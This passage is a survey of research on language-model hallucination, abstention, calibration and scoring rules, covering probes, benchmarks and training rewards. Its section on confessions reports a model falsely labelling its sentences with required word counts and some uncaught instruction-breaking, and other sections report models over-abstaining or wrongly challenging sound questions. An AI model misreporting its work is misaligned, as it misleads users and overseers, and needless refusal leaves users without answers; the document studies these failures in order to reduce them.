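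Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers traced how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, affect one another. They found a circuit, or group of connected features, that is active by default and makes the model say it has too little information to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines.

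The evidence so far only shows which features are active together. The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Michael Batkin, and the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features had the same effect, so these features help determine whether the model answers. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in a small Google model and also tested them by intervention.

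Anthropic reports that the circuit can misfire on its own when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. Something like this could explain the invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since his name appears on many papers. However, the experiment covered a different model and didn't measure how many hallucinations start this way. Tracing the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

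The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a particular question about that person. It doesn't help when a model has learned something false about someone famous. Ashuach and colleagues cite a study by Chi and others which found that hidden states looked the same whether a model was recalling true or false information. If that holds generally, no probe will catch this kind of error.

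### Restraint that models encode but do not express

A model may do better at detecting that a question can't be answered at all. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of cases built from simulated videos of moving objects. The model could work out the answer in one case of each pair. In the other, a wall hid the outcome, the video stopped too early, or the question was about something the model could not determine from the video, such as a ball of a colour that never appeared.

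When the prompt didn't mention abstention, 16 vision-language models abstained on between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable cases. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 30% to 83%, while its abstentions on answerable cases rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%.

Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable cases. To check that a probe had not just learned to spot a wall, they trained it on one kind of unanswerable case and tested it on another. The AUROC ranged from 57% to 91% across twelve combinations. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each combination. But the probes did about as well on cases where the model had confidently made up an answer, so the hidden states contained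 a distinction that was missing from the answer. Probes on two other open models, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-Video-7B, gave similar results.

They also computed the average difference between the hidden states for unanswerable and answerable cases in one dataset, then added it at a single layer while the model worked on another dataset. With the instruction to abstain when necessary, this raised Qwen's abstention rate on answerable cases from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference lowered the rate on unanswerable cases from 67% to 32%. These results show that this internal signal influences abstention. But both changes made the model's behaviour worse, so they don't show that adjusting the signal would make the model more reliable.

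Without the instruction, adding the difference raised Qwen's abstention rate on answerable cases only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the ordinary prompt blocks the signal from reaching the output. This explanation doesn't fit every model, since the same intervention raised LLaVA's rate from 13% to 50% without the instruction.

There is good evidence that models have an internal signal when the information needed to answer is missing, and that they mainly need to report it, because an instruction alone made them hold back in many of the cases where they should have but previously had not. The evidence is much weaker for factual questions. Most of what probes detect on those questions can also be detected in another model's hidden states, and the part found only in the model's own states would flag few additional errors.

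## Tests of whether language models decline to answer

By default, language models often answer when a simple instruction would make them abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models, because most of these tests count "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being correct, so a model gets its highest expected score by never abstaining.

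Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with an instruction never to abstain.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

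Without the instruction, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only six percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions that it had previously declined. It had therefore mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, but declining them had lowered its accuracy score.

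Kalai and colleagues selected ten tests from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to see whether they give credit for "I don't know". Nine give essentially none. They include multiple-choice exams, mathematics problems and SWE-bench, a programming test that scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

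The survey covers only the tests that leaderboards feature most prominently. Other tests reward abstention, including one on social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't offset the many that reward guessing. Their survey shows that the incentive to guess exists but does not measure how much of today's hallucination that incentive causes.

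### Stating the penalty in the question

Their remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer, give zero for an abstention, and state this rule in the question. An answer with a probability p of being correct then earns p − L × (1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Penalties of 0, 1 and 9 give thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%.

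This is the threshold from Chow's rule, and some school exams have long used such penalties. Telling the model the penalty is new. A model with 60% confidence in its answer should answer if the penalty L is 1 and abstain if L is 3, so it can't choose correctly unless it is given L. With this rule, the test's designer also doesn't have to decide how harmful each error would be in real life.

The same rule can be written as a reward without changing how it ranks strategies. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns L/(1 + L), which is 0.75 points for L = 3.

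### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this change would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models from 2025. The method was a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they are consistent, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

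They first ran the test without mentioning any scoring rule, then added the reward version of the rule to every question, at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score per question without the check and, after the arrow, with it. At L = 0 the score is the accuracy.

| | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
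|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions did not state a rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. But it also prevented many errors. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell by seven percentage points (the wrong-answer rates are accuracy minus the score at L = 1). For all four models, the check is worth using if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

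With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At L = 0, the gain in accuracy came from a second attempt and not from abstention, because the model had instructions never to abstain and so picked the better of its two answers in step 3. At L = 1, the check helped even when only the grader knew the penalty, so penalising errors was enough to reverse the incentive. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised the scores of all four models, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

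At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, lower than if they had said "I don't know" to every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

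A model may abstain more because it compares its chance of being correct with the threshold, or only because the prompt mentions abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished between these explanations by testing 12 small open models, from three stages of post-training in each of four model families. Each model answered 500 trivia questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule. Half of the tests added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt. The table gives the average abstention rates.

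| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect. Changing the threshold had almost none, and with the rule alone, the models even abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher. They also sometimes declined a question at one threshold (such as 50%) but answered it at a higher one (such as 90%), which is contradictory unless the rule itself changes the model's confidence estimate. On average, the models did this on 13.5% of the questions, and one did so on 40%.

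Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that probability is 80%, a model should give the answer when the threshold for answering is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

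An engineer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon recalibrated P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, on labelled questions, and gave the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. In the penalty version of the scoring, the outside threshold averaged about 0.18 points per question and the "I abstain" line 0.05. But the advantage depended on recalibrating with similar questions. After recalibration on one trivia collection, the system answered too many questions from a harder one, and at the 75% threshold it scored worse than if it had always abstained.

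Eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters also barely responded to the threshold when the extra line was present. Moon did not test frontier models, and those in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold. But Moon cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. A high abstention rate under a stated rule is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the rule. A better test also checks whether the model's decisions change sensibly with the threshold.

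### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, runs the best-known current test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a name.

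The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that the prompt also say how much better, which this one does not. Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

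It ranges from −100 to 100 and corresponds to L = 1, so answering pays above a 50% chance of being correct. The hallucination rate is a separate measure:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

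GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy in November 2025, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Out of 100 questions, it did not answer 61 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to about 49 of those. By the formula, its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36 right but gave about 31 wrong answers, and it had the best index of all 36 models, 4.8.

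A low hallucination rate can mislead too. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 correct ones per 100 questions. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku declined far more often, but its answers were no more reliable. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, its index of zero would also have ranked it fourth of the 36 models.

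### Scores since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the test on 16 November 2025, only three models had an index above zero. By early March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists these leaders as of 1 November 2026:

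| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

So the highest index rose from about 5 to 54 in a year. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so the new questions can't explain the rise. The leading models now get more questions right, and they decline more of the rest instead of answering wrongly. Carbon's index and hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, compared with 36% and 31% for the leader in 2025.

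More accurate models are still not always more willing to decline to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but judging by its index, it answers about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With no penalty, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of L = 3, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45, if neither changed its behaviour.

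Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports a similar contrast. GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 51%, while Argon got 51% right and had a rate of 15%. (Argon's rate on version 1.1 is 4%.) The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but this confuses the hallucination rate, which is lowest for Argon, with the index, where Carbon leads.

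These results don't show how often the models err in ordinary use, because the questions are deliberately difficult and the models can't search. Still, the test has gained some of the influence that Kalai and colleagues say hallucination tests usually lack. *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added the test to version 4.0 of its overall model ranking and removed accuracy tests such as MMLU-Pro.

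### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has a correct answer. People also ask questions that have none, because they leave out necessary information or assume something false. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and others introduced in 2025, tests models on many kinds of unanswerable question. Its best-known finding is that training a model to reason step by step makes it worse at abstaining. This may be because such training often rewards correct final answers, which would create the same incentive to guess as an accuracy test.

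*PHANTOMBENCH* tests models on things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026) created over 60,000 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept a name only if it never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers. Some of the names may still refer to something real, especially if it became known after 2023, when the collection ends. If a model did not abstain, they counted its response as a hallucination.

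The form of the question made a large difference. Six open models wrongly accepted 16% of the false names when asked whether the names existed, but made up an answer for 33% when asked what the names meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, accepted only 3% of a sample of invented terms when asked directly whether they existed, but gave a meaning for 35%. A user who has come across a false name is more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists.

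Larger models did not always hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations mostly became rarer up to 14 billion parameters, then increased at 32 billion. Specialised training had mixed results. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated on 47% of invented medical terms, down from 90% for the general version. But a legal model based on Mistral hallucinated on 90% of invented legal terms, up from 64%.

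The reasoning models did poorly, which agrees with AbstentionBench. A version of DeepSeek-R1 explained 67% of the invented terms when asked for their meaning. But more reasoning did not raise the rate for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, which explained 55% of the terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium. The comparison is imperfect because the model sometimes ran out of space before finishing at the medium setting, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers. If the improvement is real, the problem comes from how developers train reasoning models, not from how long the models reason.

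Jung and Gonen also found that a model's abstention rate on invented names predicted its rate on rare real names well (a correlation of 0.76) and its rate on common ones much less well (0.32). Invented names can therefore help predict behaviour on obscure topics, where answers are hard to check. The researchers noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing.

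### Doubting the answer and doubting the question

A model can fail to abstain by giving a wrong answer to a sound question or by answering a question that nobody should answer as asked. Wagner (2026), in *TWO AXES OF LLM ABSTENTION*, tested whether one confidence score can detect both failures, using five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

He sorted questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that had no answer. He then trained small classifiers on the model's confidence in its output, measured by token probabilities, and others on its hidden states. Output confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 64% to 84%. It separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 54% to 67%, because the models answered many unanswerable questions as confidently as ordinary ones. Classifiers trained on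 the hidden states made this second distinction with an AUROC of 97% to 99%. But in most cases the score that detected unanswerable questions hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, so neither score could replace the other.

The near-perfect result for hidden states depended heavily on how the questions were worded. A classifier given only the set of words in each question reached 87%. Wagner therefore repeated the test with real questions from an internet forum, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. The AUROC for hidden states fell to between 69% and 73%, compared with 59% for the words alone and 50% to 58% for output confidence. Asking a model directly whether the question's assumptions were sound gave at most 67%.

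This supports treating the two as separate abilities, at least in small models. A good score on AA-Omniscience, where every question has an answer, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a false assumption. Likewise, a model could do well on PhantomBench without being able to tell when its answer to a sound question is wrong.

### Abstaining too often

A model that always refused would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common, real concepts. Most of the models abstained much less often on these. But the three that did best on the invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more of the real ones, so part of their success seems to come from a general readiness to abstain.

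Telling a model to be careful can have the same effect. Wagner instructed Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model had explicitly challenged no false assumptions without this instruction. With it, the model challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case it wrongly said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not help identify which questions had false assumptions.

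Using Llama's hidden states to choose which questions received the instruction worked better than choosing at random. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe of those states scored as most suspicious, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. With a random 35%, it challenged 26% of the false assumptions and 20% of the sound questions. Even with the probe, the model missed more than half of the false assumptions, and some of its corrections were wrong.

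Wagner also limited the two kinds of failure separately. A system could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions it would get wrong. He checked both limits with a binomial calculation like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv used for classifiers. With one threshold on output confidence, Llama-3.1-8B met the limits but kept only 5 of its 16 correct answers (31%). It kept 12 (75%) with a second threshold on the answerability signal, and 13 (81%) with a single score that combined both signals. With only 16 correct answers, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

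## Attempts to make language models report their reliability

Wagner set his thresholds on scores from models that nobody had trained to signal doubt. Developers can change the training to reward a model for stating its confidence or abstaining, or they can leave the model unchanged and add a statistical guarantee from outside. Both approaches start from whatever confidence signal remains after post-training.

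### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training improved GPT-4's factuality scores but made its answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions less calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general pattern and blames developers for optimising accuracy without measuring calibration. It also cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

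Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used about 22,000 trivia questions to compare five open models before and after post-training. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table shows what happens if a system accepts only answers that score at least 0.95. The first two columns are derived from their published counts.

| | Answers accepted, before → after | Error rate among them | ECE on all answers |
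|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% → 25% | 4% → 25% | 10% → 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% → 31% | 3% → 26% | 4% → 40% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% → 25% | 3% → 11% | 2% → 26% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% → 24% | 3% → 11% | 2% → 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% → 40% | 4% → 23% | 7% → 37% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of that increase came from a general rise in confidence, which also lifted correct answers over the threshold. But the error rate among accepted answers rose sharply too, so a threshold chosen before post-training would be unsafe afterwards.

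A higher threshold might repair some of the damage, as it did for Model C. Huang and colleagues are pessimistic because they found that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 78% to 51%. That result doesn't hold for all post-trained models, since Wang and Zhang measured an average of 76% on four.

When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from a post-trained LLaMA model, its confident errors fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the original model, so about 85% of the extra errors disappeared. About two thirds disappeared for Qwen3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the extra errors to changes in the models' weights and only a small part to the chat format, but these counts don't seem to support that.

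In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why models are calibrated before post-training. They group sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where this share is 70%. It could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from the most likely meaning on those questions. Pretraining should make this easy improvement, provided the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

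That condition usually fails when the model writes out a chain of thought first, because the answer then depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training, which optimises something other than the pretraining loss. Only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof, but the experimental results are consistent with it. In tests on four datasets, models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated only when they had no post-training and answered in a word or a sentence.

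### Different training, different confidence

Post-training covers several methods, and they don't all change confidence in the same way. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three versions of it on the same maths problems:

- Supervised fine-tuning copies correct worked solutions from a larger model.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own solutions and makes those that reach the right answer more likely.
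- On-policy distillation also has the model write its own solutions, but trains it to match a larger model's probabilities for each token.

Li and colleagues scored confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few options. They measured this before, during and after the chain of thought. The table gives averages over four sets of maths problems. The last two columns compare the accuracy of a majority vote among all the model's attempts with that of a vote among the 10% with the highest confidence scores.

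| | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all attempts | Vote among the most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 64% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on the problems it went on to fail. On the largest of the four sets, its AUROC was 25.5%. Reversing the scores would give 74.5%, slightly better than the distilled model's 73.4%, so they still carried information about which problems the model would solve. However, an engineer would need labelled problems to find out that the scores should be reversed. Once the model trained with reinforcement learning had finished reasoning, its confidence did help identify its correct attempts. The distilled model showed the opposite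 pattern, with more confidence in wrong attempts than in correct ones towards the end of its reasoning.

The comparison covers only one small model and four sets of mathematics problems, two of which have 30 problems each. Still, it suggests that a confidence rule that works for one version of a model may not work for the next.

### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, which rewards guessing just as accuracy tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. They then subtract the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is the Brier score for that answer:

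reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong.

For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Its average reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct gives an average reward of 0.64, and one with a 50% chance gives 0.25. Claiming 95% confidence in the second answer would reduce its average reward to about 0.05.

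The reward needs the point for correctness. With the Brier score alone, the average reward is at best −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when p is 0, so a model could get the full reward by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier methods had this flaw. They also show that the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining can't replace the Brier score, because an honest fifty-fifty answer would then get an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, which is less than the zero for an absurd answer.

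They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, but they sometimes removed the relevant ones. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets, including trivia, school maths and graduate-level science.

| | Accuracy, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
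| Before training | 39.7% | 54% | 53% | 53.3% | 54% | 40% |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 50% | 37% | 53.9% | 50% | 46% |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 72% | 36% | 53.9% | 60% | 42% |
| Ordinary reward, second model rates the answer | 63.0% | 66% | 7% | 53.9% | 58% | 24% |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 69% | 3% | 56.2% | 68% | 21% |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE of the stated confidence equalled the error rate and the AUROC was 50%, as they would be for a model that always claimed to be 100% sure. The new reward lowered the ECE to 3% on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, because prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 37% to 34%.

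On familiar questions, though, the ordinarily trained model's answer probabilities ranked answers slightly better than the newly trained confidence did, so recalibrating those probabilities on labelled questions might have worked about as well as the new reward. The evidence for the new reward is stronger on the unfamiliar datasets, where it had both the best ranking and the lowest ECE.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 21% is still poor and that the model can assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. When they trained on maths problems instead, the ECE was 10% on familiar problems and 25% on unfamiliar tasks.

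### A reward for abstaining

A developer can also reward a model for abstaining, without using a confidence score. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for a correct answer, c points for an abstention and nothing for an error. This is the reward version of Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct exceeds c.

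Standard reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Suppose a model solves 20% of its training problems and c is 0.4. Always trying scores 0.2 points per problem on average and always abstaining scores 0.4, so training first pushes the model towards abstaining. Once it almost always abstains, it produces hardly any correct answers to reinforce. Arora and colleagues prove that the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. In their tests with c = 0.4, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem.

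Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log P(not wrong).

The logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, so training keeps penalizing a policy that never answers correctly. The researchers trained one model with five values of c, from 0 to 0.8, and paired each value with its own instruction. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses.

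On AIME, a high-school maths competition, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but a model that followed the threshold of c = 0.8 would be right on more than 80% of the problems it answered, and this one was right on at most two thirds. Its success rate was at most 20.9% under the boldest instruction, and therefore at most 17.8% under the most cautious one. By the original reward, the cautious model scored at most 0.76 points per problem, less than the 0.80 it would have scored by always abstaining.

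The new objective may be part of the cause. If a model solves a problem on a share p of its attempts, and p is below c, the original reward is highest if the model never tries. A short calculation shows that the new objective is highest when the model tries (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, which is 40% when c = 0.8 and p = 0.5. Some of these unwise attempts are needed to preserve the learning signal.

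The training carried over to questions that have no answer. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstaining, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as the model was instructed to be more cautious. A standard post-trained model of the same size scored 0.59.

It also worked in Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares one at a time and loses by hitting a mine. Arora and colleagues gave half a point for ending the game safely without finishing the board. Compared with training that rewarded only wins, this raised wins from 67% to 77% and cut losses to a mine from 17% to 6%. They suspect that learning to stay safe led the model to positions from which it was easier to win. The model made these decisions move by move, so a confidence score on a finished answer couldn't have guided them.

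### Stopping before the answer

Long reasoning can make it harder for a model to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked necessary information, such as school maths problems with one number removed. The models abstained less reliably than both the 83 people in a comparison study and versions of the same models without reasoning training. The reasoning models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going.

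Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, penalising reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. The training questions came from the same two collections as the test questions, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of gaps.

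An external rule can also stop the model. Arora and colleagues cite one by Davidov and others (2026) that halts the reasoning when continuing is unlikely to help. Li and colleagues cut off attempts as soon as confidence over a stretch of tokens fell below a threshold. For the model with supervised fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens.

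When to apply the threshold depends on the model. After reinforcement learning, confidence early in the reasoning did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so Li and colleagues had to wait until later in the reasoning to apply the threshold. For the distilled model, they had to apply it only in the first 60% of the reasoning, because applying it later would have removed more of the correct attempts. The system can still answer from the remaining attempts after halting one, so halting an attempt is different from abstaining.

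### Confessions

A model can also report on its answer afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and names any uncertainties. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty, and the grade does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it failed to follow an instruction.

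In one example, the user asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those word counts when their actual lengths were different, then reported the mismatch in the confession.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

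OpenAI reports that almost all the failed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Most hallucinations probably belong to the second group, because a model that gives a false date usually hasn't broken a rule that it could later report breaking. The list of uncertainties could help when the model was guessing, but OpenAI doesn't separately report how well that list predicts wrong answers. It describes the work as a proof of concept.

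### Deleting doubtful claims

None of these training methods comes with a limit on the error rate. Conformal prediction does, and Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted it to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their method removes claims from an answer until what remains is likely to be free of errors. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, it could work like this:

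1. Split each of the 99 answers into claims, and have a person mark each claim as true or false.
2. Score each claim, for example by the share of ten repeated answers that support it.
3. For each answer, record the highest score among its false claims, or 0 if it has none.
4. Sort these 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

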